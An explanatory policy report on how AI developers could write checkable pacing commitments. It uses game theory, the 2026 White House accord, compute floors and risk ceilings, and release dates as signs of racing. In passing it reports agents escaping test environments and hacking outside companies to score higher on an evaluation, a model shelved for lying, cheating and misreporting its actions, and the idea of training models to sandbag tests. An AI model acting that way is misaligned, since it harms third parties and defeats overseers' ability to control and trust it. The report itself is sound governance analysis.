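# Verifiable triggers for punishment in agreements among AI developers

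## Why a pact among AI developers needs triggers

A verifiable trigger for punishment is a clause in an agreement that names a sign the parties can check and specifies what they will do when it appears. Economists worked out much of the theory for cartels, whose members have to keep promises that no court will enforce. The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence because the heads of several leading AI companies now say they may need to slow down together, and an agreement to do so would face the same enforcement problem. In this report, a pact is an agreement among AI developers to limit how fast or how riskily they develop AI, with or without government backing. A member is pacing if it keeps to the limit and racing if it develops as fast as it can, openly or in secret.

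Members of a pact among AI developers can't see most of what matters to it. A developer can read a rival's announcements and try its products, but it can't see how many chips the rival used for training last month or how good the rival's unreleased model is. So the members have to tie punishment to something they can see, and it is better to choose it before anyone has a reason to argue about it.

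### The wish to slow down

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the arrival of advanced AI right. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, saying "I would prefer that." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that Hassabis, on a different panel, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause that every company and country joined.

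At Amodei's joint session with Hassabis, the moderator suggested that Amodei could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries, meaning China, are building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an "enforceable agreement" with them is very hard to reach. He was "very confident that we can work out" the competition between himself and Hassabis. Transformer described the executives' position more pessimistically, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone.

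On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026), who puts the count at 1,324, lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately pace automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. According to SiliconANGLE, they believe these tools do not yet exist. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

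A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

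The incident is one of two reasons Amodei gives for his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over much of the internet. His other reason is that AI has begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could become too fast for anyone to control. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety work. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt training.

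The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.
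3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, whereas in January he was confident that he and Hassabis could work things out. Altman promised to match the first step, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The speed limits, which a rival would most like others to accept first, remained a proposal. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei included them in an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-driven AI improvement, and pacing. He also reported that Anthropic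 had begun work with embedded evaluators.

### Why they race anyway

An invented example shows how people can sincerely hold these views and still race. The numbers are only illustrative. Two developers, A and B, each decide every quarter whether to pace or to race, without first seeing the other's choice.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
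| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The payoffs include everything a developer cares about, such as its revenue, its standing and its own exposure to an accident. Racing alone has the highest payoff because the racer takes the lead while others bear part of the danger it adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls that part the hazard externality. When both race, neither gains a lead and the danger is at its highest, so each gets only 1.

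Suppose they play once. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't change the payoffs, so each developer still has the same reason to race.

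Taken literally, Hassabis's "I think so" describes a milder problem. A developer that would pace whenever it was sure its rivals would too is not tempted to exploit them and needs only that assurance. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives this case when the risk of disaster is high relative to the profit from pushing on. Nobody outside the real companies knows which case describes them, and their heads have a motive to present themselves as the milder sort. The example therefore assumes the harder case, in which a developer is tempted to exploit its rivals' pacing. Even in the milder case, a developer needs some way to see that its rivals are pacing.

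Repetition changes the result. Let a payoff that comes one quarter later count 0.9 as much, one that comes two quarters later 0.81 as much, and so on. If both developers pace in every quarter, each receives a total value of

3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.

If both race in every quarter, the same sum with 1 in place of 3 comes to 10. Suppose each developer paces until the other races, then races in every later quarter, and that each learns at the end of every quarter what the other did. A developer that breaks the promise gets 4 in that quarter. Both race from the next quarter on, which is worth 10 at that point and 0.9 × 10 = 9 when the developer decides whether to break the promise. Breaking it therefore yields 4 + 9 = 13, compared with 30 for keeping it.

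The threat is also believable in a narrow sense. Once A expects B to race, A's best reply is to race too, because racing yields 1 and pacing yields 0. Neither developer therefore has to act against its own interest to carry out the punishment.

This scheme depends on two conditions. First, both developers must give enough weight to the future. With these payoffs, a developer does better by keeping the promise as long as it values next quarter's payoff at least a third as much as this quarter's. The figure of 0.9 is well above that threshold, but a developer that believed a few months' lead would settle the contest permanently would give far less weight to the quarters in which its rivals could punish it. Second, the developers must not both know which quarter is the last. If they did, neither would have a reason to pace in that quarter, because a breach could not be punished afterwards. Neither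 would then have a reason to pace in the quarter before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier quarter.

The other condition is that someone notices the cheating. If B never learned that A was racing, B would keep pacing and A would collect 4 every quarter, for a total of 40, compared with the 30 it earns by keeping its word. A would then do better by cheating, even though the payoffs and the patience are the same as before. B cannot simply infer the breach from its own results, because the payoffs are expected values, and a lost lead or a higher risk of accident may not show in anyone's accounts for years.

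### The White House accord

The nearest thing to a joint commitment among these companies dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

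- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to models that break into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company repairs faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that someone acts on them.

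Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The signatories said only that "it may make sense to codify" the steps in law later. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal commentary, notes that the accord has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, and no government certification. The signatories also did not settle who the auditors would be or what they must test.

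Some of the gaps have since narrowed. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA, citing the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding.

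The dates are an improvement. Whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 has a yes-or-no answer, whereas a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting by a certain date can miss it without breaking its word. But a company faces no consequences for missing a deadline, and because the obligations concern safety controls, it could meet every deadline and still race.

Gan reaches the same conclusion with a formal model. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power goes into making models more capable, and each gains from arriving first. They pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, but a common rule on those shares would lengthen it to 69 months. Audits do not reduce what each developer gains by speeding up, so in the model the accord does not slow the race. Making every developer devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would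 cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 54 percent, while the common rule would cut it to about 4 percent. These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the developers would race as fast as he had assumed.

In Gan's model, each developer fixes its research share once and keeps it, so none can respond to a rival's breach. When a single developer slows to the coordinated share, its rivals slow only part of the way, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds everyone. That finding is about unconditional restraint. In the repeated example above, by contrast, developers can make their own pacing depend on what they learn about the others.

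A promise without a penalty can still have some effect. Amodei describes job candidates who turned other companies down and told them they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, after which those companies took more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure. But this pressure rewards what outsiders can see, and they can't see secret racing. Amodei also grants that the pressure works best when it comes from the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi treats that concession as the central point, because a company that races in order to set a good example induces others to race too.

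### The parts of a trigger

Suppose two neighbours share a well in a dry summer. Each promises to draw no more than 200 litres a day, but neither can watch the other's pump. Both can see the water level, so they paint a mark on the wall of the well and agree that if the water is below it on a Sunday evening, each may pump as much as they like for the next month.

The water level is the indicator, something others can observe that tends to differ depending on whether the promise is kept. The painted mark is the alarm line. The trigger is the rule that a reading below the mark leads to the response, which is the month of free pumping. For AI developers, the indicator might be computing power or a model's release date, and the response might be a return to full-speed development for a set time.

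The water level can also fall because of a heatwave. Suppose it would end below the mark in 5 of 100 weeks in which both neighbours kept their word, and in 60 of 100 weeks in which one of them secretly overdrew. The false alarm rate is then 5 percent and the detection rate is 60 percent, so the cheat escapes notice in the other 40 weeks. In the example of the two developers, the period is a quarter instead of a week. The total of 13 for a breach assumed a detection rate of 100 percent and no false alarms, while the total of 40 assumed a detection rate of zero. Any real indicator for AI development will fall somewhere between these extremes.

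### Hidden conduct and hidden outcomes

A pact's members lack two kinds of information about each other. Hidden conduct is what a company did, such as how much computing power it used for research or whether it skipped a safety test. A hidden outcome is what the company achieved, such as a model, used only in-house, that is far stronger than anything on the market. An indicator that reveals one may reveal little about the other.

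In many industries, conduct predicts outcomes fairly well, so counting the machines gives a fair idea of the output. The link is looser in AI research. In Gan's calibration, the same computing power yields research progress ten times as fast at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom, because better models help to build their successors. At any given level, four times the computing power only doubles the pace. These numbers are Gan's assumptions, but Amodei worries about the same mechanism. If it operates, two developers with identical chip use can have models of very different capability, and a rule based only on chip use will miss the difference. A rule based only on capability can be triggered by a company that stayed within every limit and had a good idea.

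Some outcomes also happen without anyone deciding on them. Amodei stresses that OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that three signatories of the accord (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) have disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments. A pact that limits what models may do, as well as what companies may do, has to specify in advance whether such an accident is a breach.

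## Writing promises whose breach leaves a trace

The promises in a pact determine what its members will later have to observe about one another. If two developers promise to "develop AI responsibly", neither can catch the other breaking the promise, because they haven't said what would count as a breach. If they promise not to start a new training run before 1 March, a breach is a definite event, and they can work out who could observe it. Careful wording can reduce the number of hidden facts on which a judgement depends, though it can't make hidden conduct visible.

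### If-then commitments

AI companies have published conditional promises about their own models since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, called them if-then commitments in 2024, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, delaying development or release if necessary. In his main example, X is the ability to talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Y means that users can't get this advice from the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model. Nobody can safely test for X directly, so companies use easier tests and can act when the results suggest that a model is close to X.

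An if-then commitment resembles a trigger, but it governs the company's own safeguards and specifies no response from rivals. To punish a breach, a rival would have to know that the model had reached capability X and that safeguard Y was missing, and the company holds the information on both. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

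He also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if someone outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model. This clause is itself a trigger, but a weak one, because it depends on a rival's unreleased model and the company that wants to be released from its promise judges whether the condition is met. Anthropic once committed to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

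### Four ways to limit the pace

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's scenario, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four options for slowing AI development in the United States. The group assumes that the federal government would enforce them but thinks coordination between companies could be enough for some.

The simplest option is a pause. Each company would use its computing power only to run finished models (inference) for outside customers, and would leave any spare capacity idle. An observer would have to confirm only that no chips were training or improving a model. A company could still generate training data before the pause and store it for use afterward, and its engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

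Compute floors would let some research continue. Of every 100 chips, at least 70 would serve outside customers and at least 25 would be used for safety research published by the company, leaving at most 5 for making models more capable. An observer would have to check that the customers are real and that their use isn't disguised research. For instance, a company could have an outside firm use its models to produce training data and send the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

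Safety research is harder to check, because most research mixes safety with capability and the company understands its own work far better than an inspector does. The group would therefore check whether the company published the work instead of asking what it was for. A company that spent those 25 chips on capability research would pay for all of it and share the results with every competitor. But a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the research less useful. The group would start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability work.

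Because the floors leave so little for capability research, a small evasion has a large effect. Suppose developer A secretly moves 5 of its 70 customer chips into capability work. The share of its chips serving customers falls only from 70 to 65 percent, but the number used for capability work doubles from 5 to 10. If four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, A's capability research becomes about 1.4 times as fast. Even without cheating, the published safety research would advance capability somewhat. The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that it would help as much as another 5 chips would.

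The floors would also require a large change in how companies operate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading developer's accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That company would have to more than double its customer share to reach 70 percent. Gan also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A company with such a pool can shift chips from customers to research without buying or building anything that an outsider might notice.

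A limit on model age would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule has the most effect when models are improving quickly, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development would expect to give up little by accepting it. It also means the public gets a model before the company's researchers can use it to build the next one. An observer would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. If testing and safety work were exempt, a company could pass off capability work as one of them. A company might also keep updating an old model and date it from the original training run, unless the pact says how much new training makes a new model.

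The last option limits danger directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a ceiling such as 1 percent a month. It could do so by slowing down, using a safer design or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. The group considers this the best option if done well, but expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates. It also concedes that nobody could prove an assessor's judgement was biased. Whether a company has diverted chips is a more clear-cut question.

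### What others must be able to observe

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) turns these options into six rules and lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each. A rival in a pact would need to have the same information or trust someone who did.

| Rule | What the company must do | What others must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | Do no capability or safety research with its compute | That no compute trains or improves models |
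| Pause with safety research | Stop dedicated capability research and give its compute to safety | That capability research has stopped and that safety compute does safety research |
| Compute floors | Give minimum shares to customers and to safety research | How the company classifies its compute; the published safety research |
| Safety floor | Take compute for safety from customers and leave capability research alone | How the company classifies its compute; the published safety research |
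| Limit on model age | Do capability research only with models from a set number of months earlier | Which model capability research uses |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a cap, slowing down if necessary | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The two pauses show that a more beneficial rule can be harder to verify. Under the first, all compute goes to customers, so an observer only has to tell training from inference, which cloud providers can already do. The second lets the company use the freed compute for safety research, so the observer also has to tell safety research from capability research. In Gan's scenario, however, safety knowledge grows more than four times as fast under the second pause as under the first.

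The risk ceiling looks closest to the real aim, and the other rules are proxies for it. Rules on compute fix how long development takes but leave the risk uncertain, because nobody knows how much protection safety research provides. If it provides none, Gan's results show that full compliance with the compute floors raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and full compliance with the limit on model age raises it by 16.8. The risk rises because slower development means the company operates each dangerous model for more months without learning anything useful in that time.

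A ceiling limits the monthly risk but leaves the delay uncertain. Gan set the ceiling so that it would delay development by 12 months. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as he assumed, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Few developers would wait that long while a rival outside the pact caught up. A monthly limit also doesn't guarantee a low total risk. The probability of catastrophe could reach 77 percent if three companies were together at the ceiling throughout the 30 months that development takes in the scenario, although the policies Gan simulated kept it far lower.

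Gan also compared the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. The floors reduced the probability of catastrophe in every case, by between 15 and 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase, because it delays development late, when the models in use are already dangerous. Like Gan's earlier figures, these describe a scenario and assume that companies obey and that assessors can measure the risk. The ceiling would lose the most effectiveness if assessors couldn't measure the risk well. The case for promising something about compute is therefore fairly strong in a pact whose members distrust one another, even though compute isn't anyone's ultimate concern.

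### Why results make poor triggers

Judging companies by outcomes instead of conduct fails for the worst outcomes, because the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence of care. Suppose a catastrophe occurs in 1 of 100 quarters when a company paces and in 5 of 100 when it races. An observer who starts out thinking pacing and racing are equally likely should raise the probability of pacing from 50 percent to only 51 percent after a quiet quarter, and to 54 percent after a quiet year. Once a catastrophe occurs, punishment no longer has a purpose. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about its ceiling, arguing that assessors have to look ahead because a single failure may be irreversible.

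Capability is a more informative result, since a company that races will tend to have better models. But a company that kept to every limit can also make a sudden jump, so a pact that punished every jump would give companies a reason to hide how capable their models are, which they could do by training a model to perform badly in tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by searching the company's research for signs of it. Karnofsky notes that tests can also mislead when everyone is honest, because a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, or may have memorised the answers.

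Assessments of danger have the same weakness. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe. A promise to keep assessed risk below a ceiling would have relied on audits like these.

The AI Futures Project gives capability a smaller role. Auditors would measure it to check whether the compute floors were working, and the government would tighten or loosen the floors accordingly. A pact could similarly respond to an unexpected result with an inspection or a revision of the limits, and impose punishment only on evidence about conduct.

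### What makes a good indicator

A pact's members can judge any proposed indicator by five tests:

- It moves with conduct. The reading should usually differ between a company that paces and one that races. A company's spending on safety staff might rise in both cases.
- It arrives in time. If the only evidence came once a year, developer A could race unnoticed for four quarters before B responded.
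- It points to one company. The water level in the shared well shows that someone overdrew, but leaves each neighbour free to blame the other.
- It is costly to fake. A false percentage in a company's own report costs no more to write than a true one.
- A company can show it without giving away secrets. Otherwise honest companies will resist the check as much as dishonest ones.

Few indicators pass all five tests. A company's self-reported compute share changes with its conduct, identifies the company and reveals little, but is trivial to fake. Having an outside assessor check the figure makes lying harder but exposes more of the company's work. Published safety research is hard to fake, because the company has to give real results to its rivals, but it may appear months after the computation behind it, and publishing some of the code would reveal how a model is built. The AI Futures Project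 would let companies withhold such code with prior approval, while auditors would still see the full record. Assessed risk does worst on the first test, because an estimate can rise when the assessors change their minds, even if the company has changed nothing.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had stopped some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers. Neither had promised a rival anything, but their announcements are real examples of the kind of statement that parties to a pact would have to check.

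OpenAI made the first on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of the work it had stopped was reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that OpenAI stopped work again in late September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions.

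| Announcement | What the company said it had stopped | What outsiders could see | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until further notice; many jobs involving its unreleased model Astra | The announcement, and a White House official's remark that OpenAI had reported plans to delay Astra | That the runs stopped, on which dates, and what the chips did instead |
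| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own; higher-risk reinforcement learning on such models, for "several weeks" | The announcement; outside testers would also have known that their own work had stopped | Which training counted as higher-risk, when it stopped, and how much continued |
| OpenAI, late September | One training run, permanently; "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models | OpenAI's published report | Which models counted, whether the work stopped, and whether OpenAI had met its own conditions for resuming |

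All three pauses were partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during its first pause, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. That may have been sensible, since OpenAI said it was using the smaller runs to test its safeguards. But even if a rival had seen that OpenAI's chips were running, it could not have told from that whether the pause was genuine.

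The delay to Astra was no easier to check, because OpenAI had not made clear when it would release the model. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August and disclosed this on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The only public evidence for the stop and the restart was OpenAI's own account.

Anthropic's pause shows that outsiders can badly misjudge who is slowing down. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging. OpenAI had slowed, while Anthropic had said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed its safeguards. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped some training after the July incidents. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by then, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A rival that set its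 own pace by the public record in mid-August would not have known about Anthropic's pause.

If OpenAI's September statement were a term in a pact, two honest readers could disagree about whether a given run was a breach. "With tool-use" may apply only to inference, in which case OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models, or it may also apply to training and evaluation, in which case training without tools could continue. The statement also left OpenAI to judge whether it had met the two conditions for ending the pause, which were closing the gap in its restrictions and doing more security testing.

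None of this suggests that either company lied, but a company that was racing could have published the same announcements. In the example of A and B, A would gain if it announced a pause and B believed it. Anthropic distinguishes decisions within one company from pacing across the field, which it says "should be legible and verifiable".

For a rival to be able to rely on a pause like the one in August, OpenAI would need to state when the two weeks began and identify the suspended runs to an outside assessor, by name or by the number of chips they use. It would also need to cap the total compute for the smaller runs that continue, so that it couldn't split a large run into small ones. The assessor would confirm the stop from the company's job records during the pause and tell the other members before any suspended run restarted. The company could keep its methods and results private, because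 the assessor would report only whether the listed runs had stopped and whether the rest had stayed under the cap.

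## Release dates and other public signs

Rivals can see a developer's release dates, published test scores and safety documents, prices, job advertisements and executives' public statements without its permission. An outside assessor can check a company's job records only if the company allows it. Everyone sees the same public information at the same time, so the members of a pact could disagree only about what it means.

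| Sign | What it can reveal | How late it comes | How easily a company can shape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | That a model of a certain strength exists | Weeks or months after training, or never | Easily, because it picks the date |
| Interval between releases | How often research becomes a product | After several releases | Easily, by splitting or bundling products |
| Benchmark score | Roughly how capable a model is | Usually at release | Partly, because outsiders can rerun tests only on models they can use |
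| System card or required report | Test results and sometimes the company's estimate of its own speed | At release or on a fixed schedule | Partly, through what it leaves out |
| Price | Costs and competition | At once | Easily |
| Job advertisement | A plan to expand a team | Possibly months before the work | Easily, by hiring privately |
| Public statement | What the company wants others to believe, and sometimes an awkward fact | At any time | Very easily |

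### Why one more release proves little

As an indicator, a release date is exact and points to one company, and a company can't fake a model that customers are already using. But the date may have little to do with how the company is behaving now.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. If developers A and B agreed that each could resume full-speed development whenever the other took first place, the trigger would be met in most quarters at that rate.

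Those changes happened while everyone was racing, so they don't show how often the lead would change under a pact. Releases would also continue after a pact began, because a promise to limit training would not stop developers from releasing models they had already finished. For the first few months, a release would mostly be evidence of what a company did before it joined.

Releases are also hard to count. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.1 Sol came next, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI therefore released models under six names in eleven weeks, but only two were versions of its flagship, Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable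 and Claude Mythos are one underlying model under two names, with stricter safeguards on Fable.

A company may also release a model in response to its rivals. Between the two Astra releases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on a broader index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to release a new model in November, whether or not its research had sped up.

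### The model that OpenAI shelved

A missing release is not a reliable sign of restraint either. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September because the model, though better at complex tasks, was worse at staying within the limits users set and at reporting what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that OpenAI would keep refining the underlying model and that the work could contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

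OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A company with such a bar can train models faster while releasing fewer of them.

OpenAI also had at least one other unreleased model at the time, which outsiders learned about only because an agent running on it escaped. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that this agent, whose escape led to the late-September pause, was not running on GPT-6.1 Astra.

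A rival watching only releases would have seen no new Astra in October. This may partly have reflected a real slowdown caused by the pause, but the rival would have seen the same thing if OpenAI had withheld one product without pausing anything.

### From internal use to release

Three dates matter for any model: when training ended, when employees began using it, and when customers got it. Companies routinely announce the third. According to IFP, a US think tank, US law hardly requires anyone to disclose the difference in capability between a company's internal and public models. The known dates therefore mostly show the minimum time a company had a model before releasing it.

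| Model | Existed by | Release | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented test results | 16 April 2025 | Almost four months |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 18 August 2026, when OpenAI said it had stopped jobs involving it | Early September 2026 | About two weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026 | Shelved | No release |
| Anthropic "Model 2" | July 2026, end of training | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | Three months |
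| Anthropic "Model 3" | August–September 2026, end of training | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | Five weeks |
| Anthropic "Model 4" | September–October 2026, end of training | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | Days |

The three Anthropic codenames come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and examined the company's internal data from August to October. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the training dates and says METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released. The codenames don't show whether Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, is one of the three. If it was Model 2, Anthropic released it more than three months after training ended, whereas if it was Model 4, the gap was at most about ten weeks and may have been much shorter.

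The most important date for a pact would be the start of internal use, which the end of training doesn't mark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes engineers using the models before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, but doesn't say when this use began. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

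Even the release date can be ambiguous. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable, which gave ordinary subscribers the capabilities of Mythos, a model it had not released to them (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*). Approved organisations can now apply for Mythos itself. A trigger based on release would have to specify whether access for approved organisations counts.

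### What a release trigger rewards

If a release triggers punishment, a developer that has broken the limit can avoid punishment by not releasing its model. The developer loses the sales but can still use the model to build its next one.

In the example, A gets 4 in a quarter when it races while B paces. Suppose 0.5 of that comes from selling the models A develops by racing, and B can learn of the racing only from a release. If A releases a model in the first quarter, B races from the next quarter on, and the breach is worth 4 + 9 = 13 to A, as before. If A releases nothing, B never responds and A gets 3.5 in every quarter, for a total of 3.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 35, compared with 30 for pacing. Racing without releasing anything is better for A than pacing as long as sales make up less than 1 of the 4.

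A real company may depend much more on sales, especially if it has to pay for chips or satisfy investors. But the more useful AI becomes for AI research, the more a company gains from a model it never sells. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central estimate is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though METR stresses how uncertain that number is.

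Internal use is also the stage outsiders most need to see. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July were running on unreleased models. IFP warns, more speculatively, that a growing gap between internal and public models could concentrate economic power in the company with the better models. A release trigger would encourage companies to widen that gap and would delay testing by independent researchers.

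The AI Futures Project's proposed pause avoids this problem by explicitly covering internal models. The project's limit on model age would go further and reverse the gap. Release dates alone can't show whether a company obeys either rule.

Release dates and other public signs could still help check what companies declare. Suppose each member had to register every large training run when it began and when it ended. If A then released a model that matched no registered run, B would have evidence of a false declaration. That trigger would be much more specific than "A released a strong model", and A wouldn't be punished for releasing a model it had declared. It would miss any undeclared model that A never released.

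### Benchmark scores

A released model's scores also indicate how capable it is. Since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. If a pact aimed to halve that rate, a developer that complied would gain 1.75 points in a quarter, and one that kept to the old rate would gain 3.5. The difference of 1.75 points is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model, since Epoch's 90 percent ranges for o1, o3 and two other models of that period are each about 3 to 5 points wide. The faster developer would need two or three quarters to get that far ahead, and outsiders could measure its lead only after it released a model.

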